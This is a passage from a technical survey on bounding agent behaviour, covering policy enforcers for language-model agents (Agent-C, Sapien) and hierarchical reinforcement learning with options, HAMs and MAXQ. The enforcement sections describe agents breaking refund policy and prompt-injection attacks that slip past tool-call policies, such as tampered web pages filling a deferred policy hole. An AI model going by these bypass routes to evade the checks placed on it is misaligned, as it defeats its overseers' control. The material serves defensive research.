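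The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They included 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 adversarial scenarios of each type, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one retail task, the customer insists on a PayPal refund for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund although its instructions ruled it out, but with Agent-C the model refused and passed the case to a person.

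| Model and service | Kept to policy, without → with Agent-C | Task success | Harm in adversarial scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% | 5.9% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
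| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |

The perfect compliance follows from the proof, so it mostly confirms that the software works. Task success is more informative, as it was with shields, and it rose in every row. Some of that gain arises because a task counts as a success only if the agent also kept to the policy, so an unrestricted agent gets no credit for finishing a task by breaking a rule. Agent-C also didn't always outperform other enforcers. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, an earlier rule-based system, AgentSpec, succeeded on 38.7% against Agent-C's 35.8%, although AgentSpec let the agent break the policy in about a fifth of tasks.

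With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C's checks raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds and increased memory use by about 3%.

Formal rules are also awkward to write, so Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language. The smallest Qwen model reached 100% compliance and 42.1% task success with the translated rules, the same as with the hand-written ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one set of tasks.

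### Rules written afresh for each request

A shop can write its refund rules in advance because its agent has a narrow job. A personal assistant might pay an invoice and then summarise an inbox, and the payment tool is appropriate only for the first task. Researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst built Sapien for such assistants. It has a language model write a new policy for each request.

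The policy-writing model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation. This protects it from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

A Sapien policy is a regular expression, a pattern that describes the permitted sequences of calls. A dot means "then", a plus sign "or", a star "any number of times", and two vertical bars let two sequences interleave. An @ sign saves a call and its result under a name. This pattern would handle a refund on order 71:

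```
(find_user@u || get_order(order=71)@o)
  . refund(order=71, amount=PREDICATE(ok))
```

Here `ok` is a short Python function that checks that customer `u` owns order `o` and that the amount is no more than the order's total. `refund` appears only once in the pattern, so the agent can't make a second refund. But `find_user` also appears only once, so a customer who mistypes their email gets no second attempt. The policy writer has to anticipate this and add a star to allow repeats.

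Sapien compiles the pattern into an automaton, a network of states joined by permitted calls, and tracks every state the agent could be in. Tiffany and colleagues describe an agent that has to forward an invoice and reply to Bob, with an inbox search before each. After two searches, either search could belong to either task, so Sapien keeps both interpretations. When the agent forwards the invoice, Sapien drops the interpretation that pairs forwarding with the search that didn't find the invoice. Checks like these take less than a millisecond.

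Sapien has no proof like Agent-C's. Tiffany and colleagues rely instead on what they call an informal invariant, that the policy reflects the user's intent. They allow for an attacker who completely controls the agent's own model, but they assume that the policy-writing model works properly on clean input, that the request comes from the user, that the tools behave as documented and that no call can bypass Sapien.

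The researchers tested Sapien's security by determining whether each policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal, rather than by trying attacks on a particular model. They used 949 attacks on AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks, and 212 on Toolathlon, which has 108 longer ones. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out between 93.2% and 95.2% of the attacks, depending on which of four models wrote them. A simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out between 82.7% and 86.8%. The Toolathlon attacks used tools that the task itself needed, and Sapien ruled out 64.6% of them, compared with 32.4% for the list. Automated checks settled many of the cases and the researchers judged the rest by hand, so an attack counted as ruled out was not necessarily proved impossible.

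Agents completed almost as many tasks with the restrictions as without them. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. A typical failure came from a wrong guess about data that the policy writer hadn't seen. For example, one rule required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31% of blocked calls were followed by a permitted one. Most of the blocked calls on AgentDojo were attempts to make the one change that the task required, and there was no other way to make it.

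Sapien is slow on short tasks. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy, and writing the policy accounted for most of the difference. On Toolathlon, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

### Learned components inside the bound

Sapien can also use a model while the agent is working, either to judge a proposed call or to write more of the policy. These two uses affect the guarantee very differently.

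Suppose the user asks for a summary of some notes and wants it emailed to Alice. Ordinary code can check the recipient, but it can't tell whether the summary is faithful. A Sapien policy can put that question to a judge model, which sees only the notes and the draft email. If $D$ is the set of calls that the ordinary rules allow and $G$ is the set that the judge approves, the permitted calls are

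$$D \cap G \subseteq D$$

An attacker who fools the judge therefore gains nothing beyond $D$. The agent can still send only one email, only to Alice and only after reading the notes. The guarantee doesn't cover the content of the email.

Suppose the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a to-do list at a web address. Nobody can write precise rules for those tasks before reading the list. Sapien's policy therefore lets the agent fetch the page and then leaves a hole, written `defer`. Once the page arrives, the policy-writing model reads the list and writes a sub-policy, which Sapien inserts into the hole.

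A mistake here can add to the permitted calls. If an attacker has edited the page, the sub-policy might allow a payment to the attacker. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the instructions to the page, so a tampered page is like a tampered request. That may assign responsibility fairly, but it doesn't restore the bound. In their security test, they count a hole filled from attacker-controlled text as permitting every tool call. The guarantee then covers only the calls before the hole, because the agent can do its damage before it reaches any later rules. A fixed outer rule, such as a ban on payments throughout the task, would limit the damage just as $D$ limits a fooled judge.

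A model also writes the original policy. Once a policy has no holes, it bounds the agent's tool calls whatever the agent's model does, but whether it is the right policy still depends on the model that wrote it. A person could read the policy before the agent starts, but Sapien is meant to work without this review.

*MENTOR* uses a model to label tool results written in ordinary language so that formal rules can refer to them. If the model labelled a failed identity check as successful, the enforcer would allow the refund even though it applied the rules correctly. Such an error can permit actions that the rules are meant to block, so testing the labels matters as much as testing the rules.

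### Checking a finished call or restricting the search

Language-model agents also face the choice between masking the whole search and masking only the final move. Agent-C's two ways of retrying offer a partial comparison. On the retail tasks with the smallest Qwen model, backing up within the generated text gave 42.1% task success and used about 360 output tokens per run, compared with 36.5% and about 600 tokens when the model was prompted again. Compliance was 100% with both methods, so backing up within the text improved task success and efficiency but not safety.

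*Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) applies restrictions inside a tree search. A language model turns a user's strategy into pairs, each with a plain-language intention and a constraint that a program can check. In the board game Risk, the intention might be to reinforce a border and the constraint to place five troops on territory A. At each new node, the model suggests actions, and the search adds only those that satisfy the current constraint. A final check removes unsupported actions from the finished plan but doesn't replace them, so the plan may have gaps.

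They compared this with a filter applied after generation, on 100 Risk examples with GPT-4.1. They measured how far the proposed troop placement was from the correct one. Applying the constraints during the search reduced this distance from 0.86 to 0.75 and the time from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds. Filtering afterwards often failed because an early violation had already spoiled the plan.

On the full set of 1,053 examples, ordinary tree search with GPT-4.1 scored 0.76 and constrained search scored 0.51. Step-by-step reasoning without search scored 0.54, so for this model most of the benefit was available with less computation. The gain was clearer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where constrained search raised accuracy from 65.1% to 70.2%.

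These constraints are a model's interpretation of what the user wants. Alrashedy and colleagues list misread strategies, missing constraints and overly strict ones among the failures. When they deliberately altered the troop numbers in up to 30% of the constraints, the results got worse only gradually. That tolerance for errors is useful in a planning aid, but a safety bound has to meet a different standard, because a single wrong constraint may be enough to permit a forbidden action.

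In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) restrict the model while it is writing out an action. Their agents do household tasks in simulated homes. A person describes each possible action in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, by listing what must be true beforehand and what the action makes true or false. For example, putting an apple in the fridge might require the agent to be holding the apple and the fridge to be open.

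If $s$ is the current set of facts and $u$ is the part of an action written so far, the next token $v$ must belong to

$$C(s,u) = \{v : u \cdot v \text{ begins an action that is possible in } s\}$$

Every other token gets a probability of zero. While the fridge is closed, the model can write an action that opens it but not one that puts the apple inside. After each complete action, the software updates the facts and computes a new mask. A tree search then chooses among the remaining tokens, using a score much like MuZero's.

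According to the PDDL description, each action in a plan is therefore possible in the state that the previous action leaves. The plan can also be executed in the simulated home if the description is accurate and the agent has identified the objects correctly.

These are the success rates for the largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld:

| Method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
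|---|---|---|
| Neither mask nor search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Mask only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Mask and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Planning is harder in ALFWorld, where a successful plan can take up to 30 actions, compared with eight in VirtualHome. A mask alone ensures that every step is possible, but the steps may not lead to the goal. Search compares longer plans, but without a mask it wastes effort on impossible actions. Adding the mask to the search cut the number of generated tokens by up to a third.

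The preconditions in these tests describe what is physically possible, and the experiments included no safety rules. But the refund policy could be written in the same format. `refund` could require the facts "customer identified" and "order not yet refunded", and issuing a refund would delete the second fact. The relevant history then becomes part of the state, much as the battery level did for the delivery robot. The refund amount is harder to express, because the description would need to represent numbers or list every permitted value.

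### Harm that the rules don't catch

A tool call that the rules permit can still do harm. Of the attacks that got past Sapien, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning that ordinary code can't judge, usually in something the agent wrote, such as a file or the body of an email. One attack goal on AgentDojo was to make the agent say a particular sentence in its final reply. This goal accounted for 36% of the successful attacks there, and no rule over tool calls can stop it because the reply isn't a tool call.

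The refund policy also has gaps of this kind. A customer who invents a story about a broken camera can get €80 back without the agent breaking any rule. In trace B, the agent also reads an order before it knows who is asking, and no rule stops it from passing on the details. Kamath and colleagues observed this leak in an agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent follows a written policy. The τ-bench policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else, and Agent-C enforced this requirement.

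The recorded facts may also be wrong. For example, the agent may never record a fork that blends into a tabletop, and the planner then can't use it in a plan. In Albinhassan and colleagues' tests, about 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because the agent had missed or misidentified something. Only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the agent had recorded a usable state.

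The facts a planner tracks can be true but too vague to prevent a wrong call. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) describe a planner whose state records that a latitude is available but not which city it belongs to. The planner helps agents put their calls in the right order, and the full system beat a standard tool-calling agent by up to 28.9 percentage points. But after looking up Paris, the agent could request the forecast for Nice using Paris's coordinates. A verifier model checks each result afterwards and should reject that forecast. The check would come too late to stop a refund to the wrong customer, and Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that it can't undo such an action.

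Even an accurate trace covers only one session. A customer who opens a second chat starts with an empty trace, so the `Seq` rule above would allow another refund on the same order. The shop should check its own records by adding a condition such as `state(refunded(o)) == false` to the `Before` rule. Two simultaneous chats might still both read the record before either refund goes through. This would violate Agent-C's assumption that no other process changes the records, so the payment system has to check the record and issue the refund in one indivisible step.

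Finally, a rule about `refund` has no effect on a tool that issues vouchers, even if a voucher costs the shop just as much. The problem is worst for tools that run arbitrary code, because the enforcer would have to analyse a whole program to find out what a call does. Tiffany and colleagues blocked Toolathlon's general Python tool for every agent they tested, and required Sapien's policies to restrict which terminal commands an agent could run. They write that Sapien works best with narrow tools whose arguments make the effect explicit. For the shop, that means giving the agent a refund tool that takes an order and an amount, and no direct access to the payments database.

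## Planning only with behaviours written in advance

A shop agent with a narrow refund tool decides only when to issue a refund, because someone has already written and tested the steps. A planner can make all its choices this way. It picks a behaviour such as "go to the next doorway" and lets it run to its end before choosing again. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) called these behaviours options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* and worked out how to plan with them.

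### The parts of an option

An option $o$ is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy $\pi$ picks primitive actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state $s$.

Call the delivery robot's doorways A, B, C and D, going clockwise round the floor. The robot starts in the room between D and A, and the parcel belongs in the room between B and C. In the starting room, "go to A" could look like this:

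| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Initiation set | Every square in the room, and doorway D |
| Policy | The next step on the shortest path to A inside the room |
| Termination | Probability 0 inside the room, 1 in a doorway or anywhere outside the room |

Each room has two doorways, so eight of these options cover the floor, and the robot always chooses between two. Four choices in a row give $2^4 = 16$ plans, such as "A, B, C, D" or "A, D, A, B". A person can read all sixteen, but not the $10^{12}$ sequences of twenty single moves.

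None of the sixteen plans delivers the parcel, because these options only lead to doorways. The engineer has to add a ninth option, "deliver", which can start anywhere in the delivery room or at either of its two doorways. This gives 22 plans of up to four choices, and six of them deliver the parcel. The shortest are "A, B, deliver" and "D, C, deliver".

If an option's termination condition depends only on the current state, the option can't be set to give up after 15 moves. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination can depend on everything that has happened since the option started. Adding a step counter to the state has the same effect. A primitive action also counts as an option, which can start wherever the action is available and always ends after one step.

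### Treating an option as one action

To plan with an option, the planner needs to predict where it will end, how long it will take and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. Suppose the option starts in state $s$ and ends after $k$ steps, where $k$ may vary because the robot sometimes slips. The model of the option has a reward part and a state part:

$$R_o(s) = E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1}\right]$$

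$$M_o(s,s') = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} \Pr(o \text{ ends in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

The state part combines the probability of ending in $s'$ with the discount for the time taken. If "go to A" takes five moves 80% of the time and seven moves otherwise, its entry for A is $0.8 \times 0.97^5 + 0.2 \times 0.97^7$, or about 0.85. The robot is certain to arrive, so the entry is below 1 only because of the discount.

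The planner also needs a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Let $V_O(s)$ be the highest value that the agent can achieve from $s$ if it chooses only from the set of options $O$. The return splits at the moment when the first option ends. Up to that moment, the agent collects the option's own reward. Afterwards it is in state $s_k$ and can choose freely from $O$ again, so the rest is worth $V_O(s_k)$, discounted by $k$ steps:

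$$V_O(s) = \max_{o} E\left[r_0 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^{k} V_O(s_k)\right]$$

Averaging over the possible end states and durations turns the last term into a sum over the state part of the model:

$$V_O(s) = \max_{o}\left[R_o(s) + \sum_{s'} M_o(s,s')\, V_O(s')\right]$$

The model already accounts for the duration $k$, so the planner can treat a behaviour of any length as a single action. When every option lasts one step, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

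Suppose the floor is dry and the robot needs five moves to reach A, seven more to reach B and six to deliver. Working backwards, we get a value at B of $0.97^5 = 0.86$, where the exponent is 5 because the reward arrives on the sixth move from B. The value at A is $0.97^7 \times 0.86 = 0.69$, and the value at the start is $0.97^5 \times 0.69 = 0.60$. Computing the value of the 18-move route one move at a time gives the same result. If the route through D and C takes 26 moves, it is worth 0.47, so the planner chooses A.

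Sutton and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can last different lengths of time. Standard planning methods then converge to $V_O$, and if the option models are correct, the resulting plan achieves the value the planner calculated. Planners that simplify the problem by merging similar states generally can't guarantee this, even with correct models.

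An engineer can compute the option models from a map, or measure them by running each option many times from each square and averaging the discounted results. Sutton and colleagues describe a faster way to learn them, which uses each move to update the model of every option that would have chosen it. Option models give a learned planner's prediction errors fewer chances to build up, because the robot's route takes only three predictions instead of the 18 needed with a one-step model. However, Klissarov and colleagues warn that learned option models can accumulate bias over long stretches.

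### The four-room experiment

Sutton and colleagues tested this on a small grid of four rooms joined by four hallway squares. A move went in the intended direction two thirds of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. The discount was 0.9. Each room had two hallway options like the robot's doorway options, and the researchers supplied accurate models of all eight.

The planner used value iteration, which starts with rough values for all states and repeatedly updates them with the Bellman equation. The first goal was a hallway square. With primitive actions, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one square per round, and after two rounds most of the grid still had its starting value of zero. With hallway options alone, the first round gave accurate values to every square in the rooms next to the goal, and the second did the same for the rest of the grid. By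 then the planner had a complete optimal policy. Each round also took less computation, because a state had only two available options with two likely end points each, compared with four primitive actions with four possible next squares each.

The second goal was in the middle of a room, where no hallway option ends, so planning with hallway options alone could never completely solve the task. When the planner had both the options and the primitive actions, values spread one square at a time until they reached a hallway, and then room by room. After four rounds, the values were close to correct everywhere.

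A version that learned by trial and error, with only hallway options, did reach the second goal. It ran back and forth between hallways until a random slip landed it on the goal. In the long run it did worse than the agents that also had primitive actions. A fixed set of options limits what the agent can choose, but the places it passes through depend on the options' policies and on chance. An option can even end in a different hallway from the one it is named for, because it stops if the agent slips into the wrong one. An engineer can spot this in a log by comparing where each option ended, and after how many moves, with its model's prediction.

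### Options alone, or options added to moves

Planning with options alone restricts the agent, because every path it takes has to come from running the supplied behaviours one after another. If the engineer instead adds the same options to the primitive actions, the agent can still produce any sequence of moves, including one through the stairwell.

*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) contrasts work that uses options to extend an agent's repertoire with work that uses them to constrain it so that each part of the problem becomes simpler. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (2013) describes a design for each. The augmented problem keeps every state and primitive action and adds the longer behaviours. The abstract problem keeps only the longer behaviours and the states on the edges of regions, such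 as doorways. For the robot, the abstract problem has 244 states (four doorways times 61 battery levels), plus the start and the end, while the full problem has about 6,100.

Adding options doesn't reliably make planning or learning faster either. If value iteration starts from values that are all too high, it needs at least as many rounds with options added as without them. Jong and colleagues found something similar for learning, in a four-room grid where the agents kept their primitive actions. After 20 episodes, they gave one agent options leading to the doorways, with policies learned by replaying its stored experience. It improved sharply, but so did an agent without options that replayed the same experience to update its ordinary value estimates. In another test, an agent that learned its options and the overall task at the same time did much worse than one without options, apparently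 because the options led it to explore badly at first.

Planning with options alone is the right design for someone who wants a bound, because it restricts both search and execution, provided that the agent acts only by running the options it planned with. The robot's planner jumps from doorway to doorway in its models, so it never includes the short cut in its search, and the robot won't keep heading for a stairwell that a shield then blocks. Klissarov and colleagues describe planners that use options only to look ahead and never execute them. Such an agent's plans may be short and readable, but the options don't limit what it does.

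### Interrupting an option

Suppose the robot's state also records which doors are open, and door A closes when the robot is two moves into "go to A". If the robot has to finish every option, it walks to the closed door before it can reconsider. If it can interrupt its options, it avoids this by comparing, at each step, $Q(s,o)$, the value of carrying on with the current option, with $V(s)$, the value of choosing again. If carrying on is worth 0.40 and choosing again is worth 0.45, it switches.

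Sutton and colleagues prove that interrupting a behaviour to switch to one with a higher value never lowers the expected return, as long as the values are correct. An interrupted run matches the original up to the switch, where the agent exchanges a lower value for a higher one. The same argument applies at every later switch, so the whole interrupted policy is at least as good as the original, and strictly better from any state where a switch might happen.

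Interruption can save many steps. In one test, an agent had to cross an open area using seven controllers, each of which headed straight for its own landmark. Running from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cut the corners and took 474 steps, while the best possible path took 425. Interruption thus removed 72% of the excess steps with almost no extra planning. In another test, an agent had to push a weight to a target, but one of its two options always brought the weight to a complete stop halfway. Interruption reduced the time from over 200 steps to 121.

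Interruption weakens the bound, because it lets the agent do what Sutton and colleagues describe as "stepping outside" the original set of options. Every move still comes from one of the supplied policies, but the agent can combine pieces of them in ways nobody intended. For example, an engineer might place landmarks so that the straight lines between them go round a stairwell. If the agent can switch to another landmark halfway along a line, its new path may go through the stairwell.

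Interruption also makes the behaviour harder to predict from the plan. A robot that may switch between two options at each of 18 moves has up to $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible sequences of choices. Klissarov and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent reconsiders only every few steps. A designer could also allow interruption only for listed events, such as a closed door, and log each interruption.

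### What a fixed set of options costs

Every policy that uses only the options in $O$ is also a possible policy for the primitive actions, so

$$V_O(s) \le V^*(s)$$

where $V^*$ is the best value achievable with primitive actions. When Klissarov and colleagues warn of this loss, they cite Jong and colleagues, whose four-room tests don't measure it because the agents kept the primitive actions. The landmark task does. The best route built from complete options was 41% longer than the best route overall.

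Better-made options don't necessarily solve the problem. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) describes a room with two exits and an episode of $H$ steps. The agent's reward is roughly the number of steps left when it gets out by either exit. For each exit, the agent has a skill that always reaches it in exactly $H/2$ steps. The room also contains a state from which the agent quickly leaves through a random exit.

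An agent with primitive actions takes the gamble and gets out after about two steps, so it earns nearly 100 in a 100-step episode. An agent that has to commit to one exit earns about 50. Its skills avoid the gamble because each is meant to reach one exit, and the gamble often leads to the other. Interruption wouldn't help, since neither skill makes the move that starts the gamble. The agent needs an option that ends at either exit, but a designer who thinks of each exit as a separate destination could easily fail to write one.

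In another of their examples, interruption would help. An agent tries to reach a particular exit, but half the time it ends up next to a different exit that is nearly as good. It earns close to $H$ if it replans and takes the new exit, but about $H/2$ if it is committed to the original exit and goes all the way round to try again.

Chua and colleagues also prove that the loss is small when the task fits the division into rooms and the time a skill takes to reach an exit is predictable and close to the shortest possible. If moves inside the rooms have no random element, using these skills causes no loss. This is true for the robot on a dry floor, because the best route through the doorways is already a chain of shortest paths between them. The eight extra moves compared with the stairwell route result from the ban, and the robot would also need them if it planned with primitive actions.

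The restriction can also greatly reduce the reward an agent loses while it learns a good policy. Chua and colleagues compare these losses on a family of artificial problems built around a branching tree of depth $W$. For any learner that doesn't know the hierarchy, there is at least one of these problems on which it loses about $2^{W/2}$ times as much total reward as a learner that does. At a depth of 20, it loses about 1,000 times as much. The problems were designed to be hard to explore, so the result shows how large the benefit can be but is little guide to the benefit in an ordinary building.

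### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Whether an engineer can test each option separately and then safely let the planner combine them freely depends on the safety rule. *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021), which presents a method for learning options, suggests that a hierarchy is automatically safe if every part of it respects the safety conditions, but this does not hold for every rule.

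The stairwell ban holds for every plan, whatever values the planner has learned, if each option is safe from every state in its initiation set. An option is safe from a state if no run that starts there can enter the stairwell, however the robot slips. The first option therefore ends in some state $s_1$ without entering the stairwell. The robot can choose another option only if $s_1$ is in that option's initiation set, so the second option is also safe from $s_1$. The same reasoning covers every later option.

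The condition about starting states is easy to overlook. If the floor is dry and the robot always finishes its options, each doorway option starts either at the opposite doorway or at the robot's first square, which makes ten cases to check for the eight options. If the robot can slip, interrupt an option or run out of time halfway across a room, it might start an option from any square in that option's initiation set, which makes about 200 cases. An option that is safe from the doorway might still take the robot through the stairwell when started from another square. A computer can easily check 200 cases on a map, but checking only the original ten would not guarantee that the robot avoids the stairwell.

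The robot can also break a rule about consecutive steps when it switches from one option to another. The doorway rule requires it to leave a doorway one step after entering. "Go to A" ends in a doorway, so whether the robot keeps the rule depends on the next option. Another doorway option would take it out immediately, but "wait for instructions" would leave it blocking the doorway. Waiting is harmless in the middle of a room, so the fix is to remove the doorways from that option's initiation set.

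The claim fails outright for totals. Suppose an engineer tests every option and confirms that it never uses more than 15 units of battery. After $n$ options the robot may have used

$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n \le 15n$$

units. Four options can use at most 60, which is exactly a full battery. Five can use 75, although each of them passed its test. Small risks add up from option to option too, just as they do from move to move under a shield's threshold. A refund option that pays an order only once per run breaks the shop's rule if the agent runs it twice.

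Jain and colleagues' safety measure has the same difficulty. They call behaviour safe if its outcomes are predictable, and they penalise variance within each option, but the policy that chooses between options only maximises expected reward. The variances of independent stages add up, so without discounting, a plan with five equally variable stages has five times the variance of a single stage.

One way to control a total is to divide it in advance. With a limit of 12 units per option, any five options fit within 60, but a 13-unit leg is forbidden even if the other legs are short. It is usually better to make the total part of the state, as the robot's battery level already is, and use the initiation sets to let the robot start an option only if its remaining charge covers the most that the option could use from that square. "Never run out of charge during an option" then becomes a rule about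 individual states, and the argument used for the stairwell applies again.

The robot may still end an option with too little charge to start any other. If this leaves it in a doorway, it breaks the doorway rule, so the initiation sets have to reserve enough charge for the robot to move out of the way and stop.

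## Writing part of the policy and learning the rest

An engineer who writes a complete option has to specify every step in advance, but often knows only some of them. For example, the engineer may know that the delivery robot must scan its parcel before it leaves the room, but not whether it should wait for a trolley that blocks its way or go round it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell let the engineer write the known parts and mark the rest as choices for the agent to learn. They call such a program a hierarchy of abstract machines, or HAM.

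### A program with gaps

A machine here is a small program that is always in one of four types of state. An action state carries out a primitive action. A call state starts another machine as a subroutine. A choice state lists several possible next states and leaves the decision open. A stop state ends the machine and returns control to the machine that called it. After an action or a call, a fixed rule picks the next machine state from features of the surroundings, such as whether there is a wall ahead.

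Suppose the delivery robot can also scan parcels and wait. Its program might look like this:

```
deliver:
    scan the parcel
    until at doorway B or C:
        CHOOSE go(next doorway clockwise)
            or go(next doorway anticlockwise)
    walk to the delivery point
    stop

go(d):
    until at d:
        if the next square on the route to d is clear:
            step onto it
        else:
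            CHOOSE wait
                or step round the obstacle
    stop
```

The scan comes before the first choice, so no learned value can make the robot skip it. The robot's position in the program also records what it has already done, which a mask computed from its current square can't do.

A HAM can leave almost all of the policy to be learned, or almost none of it. One of Parr and Russell's examples is a single machine that repeatedly chooses right or down, which excludes every policy that chooses up or left. A robot can still move in a direction it did not choose, as happened on one move in five in their test maze, so a program meant to keep the robot out of the stairwell needs the same check as a shield.

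### Learning only at the choice points

Parr and Russell combine the program with its environment to find how best to make the choices. Each state of the combined problem pairs a state of the environment with a position in the program. At an action state, the agent acts and both parts may change. At a choice state, only the position in the program changes, and the agent earns no reward. The result is another Markov decision process, provided that no machine calls itself, either directly or through other machines.

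Most states in the combined problem allow only one next step, leaving nothing to decide. Parr and Russell prove that a planner can drop these states, keep only the choice points, and still find the best policy that the program allows. Everything between two choices becomes a single transition of variable length, much like an option. If no trolley blocks the robot, it has choice points only at the start and at doorways A and D. With 61 battery levels at each doorway, there are at most 123 choice points, compared with about 6,100 states in the full problem.

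Any standard planning method, including tree search, can solve the reduced problem. The search then covers only futures that the program permits, and the robot takes only actions that the program permits, however inaccurate its learned values are.

Parr and Russell's learning algorithm, HAMQ, needs neither a model of the environment nor an explicit version of the reduced problem. After each choice, the agent adds up its discounted reward $r_c$ and counts the steps $k$ until the next choice point. It then updates its estimate for the choice it made:

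$$Q(s,m,a) \leftarrow Q(s,m,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma^{k} V(s',m') - Q(s,m,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ and $m$ are the environment state and program position when the agent made choice $a$, and $s'$ and $m'$ are the state and position at the new choice point. $V$ is the highest current estimate at that new point, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the robot chose "clockwise" at the start and reached doorway A five moves later without a reward. If its estimate at A is already correct, this experience gives "clockwise" a value of 0.60, the same as that route had in the options example. With an old estimate of 0.50 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the new estimate is 0.55. HAMQ converges to the best choice at every choice point with probability 1, under suitable conditions on how the agent explores and how $\alpha$ shrinks.

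The test maze had about 3,600 states, with obstacles scattered along its corridors. The top machine chose a direction at each intersection. Another machine, used in the corridors, chose between two ways of following a wall round an obstacle and two ways of backing away from it. Following the wall fails if the obstacle has a hollow on the near side. Backing away works on every obstacle in the maze but can waste time, so the right mixture of the two was worth learning.

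With an exact model of the maze, a standard planning algorithm took 4,544 seconds to solve the full problem. Constructing the reduced problem took 866 seconds and solving it took 185, for a total of 23% of the original time. The gain was larger without a model. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for every move in every state, needed 9,000,000 steps to reach a level of performance that HAMQ reached in 270,000. Even after 20,000,000 steps, it had not matched HAMQ's final result.

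Parr and Russell acknowledge that the speed-up reflects the knowledge they put into the program. They also tested only one maze, with a program written to suit its layout. A HAM can exclude the best policy, whereas Q-learning would eventually find it.

### Sub-tasks defined by how they end

In Dietterich's MAXQ method, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, the programmer specifies less about the steps and more about the result. The programmer defines when each sub-task is over, which actions and smaller sub-tasks it may use, and a local reward for each state in which it can end. The agent learns how to complete each sub-task. The local reward guides learning inside the sub-task but doesn't count towards the agent's real reward.

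Dietterich's main example is the Taxi task. A taxi on a five-by-five grid must collect a passenger from one of four marked squares and deliver them to another, or sometimes the same one. There are 25 positions for the taxi, five for the passenger (including inside the taxi) and four destinations, which makes 500 states. The reward is −1 for each action, +20 for a delivery and −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger. The task is divided into two sub-tasks, Get and Put, which both use a third, Navigate, to drive to a marked square.

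MAXQ splits the value of an action into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

The agent is working on sub-task $i$ in state $s$ and starts $a$, which is either a primitive action or a smaller sub-task. $V(a,s)$ is the reward it expects while $a$ runs, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward it expects after $a$ ends until $i$ is finished.

Suppose the passenger is one square north of the taxi. The taxi has to move north, pick up the passenger, drive seven squares and put the passenger down. These ten actions cost 10 and the delivery earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ gets the same number by adding up the levels:

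| Part of the task | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Moving north | −1 |
| Completing Navigate after that move | 0 |
| Completing Get after Navigate (the pick-up) | −1 |
| Completing the whole task after Get (20 minus eight actions) | 12 |
| Total | 10 |

The split saves memory because each sub-task can be learned without the facts that don't affect it. Navigate works the same way with or without a passenger, and Get doesn't depend on the destination. Ordinary Q-learning stores 3,000 values for this task. MAXQ stores 14,000 if every sub-task uses the whole state, but only 632 if each uses just the relevant facts. Dietterich proves that leaving out the other facts is safe under five conditions.

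The delivery robot would save less than the taxi. After Get, the taxi is always at the passenger's square, so without discounting, its starting point doesn't affect what follows. With the robot's discount of 0.97, the later reward also depends on how long the sub-task took. The robot's battery causes another problem, as fuel does in Dietterich's example of a taxi that receives a penalty of 20 if it runs out. The penalty arrives in the middle of a drive, so Navigate can't predict its rewards without tracking the fuel. Dietterich has the programmer assign the penalty to the top-level task, which decides when to refuel.

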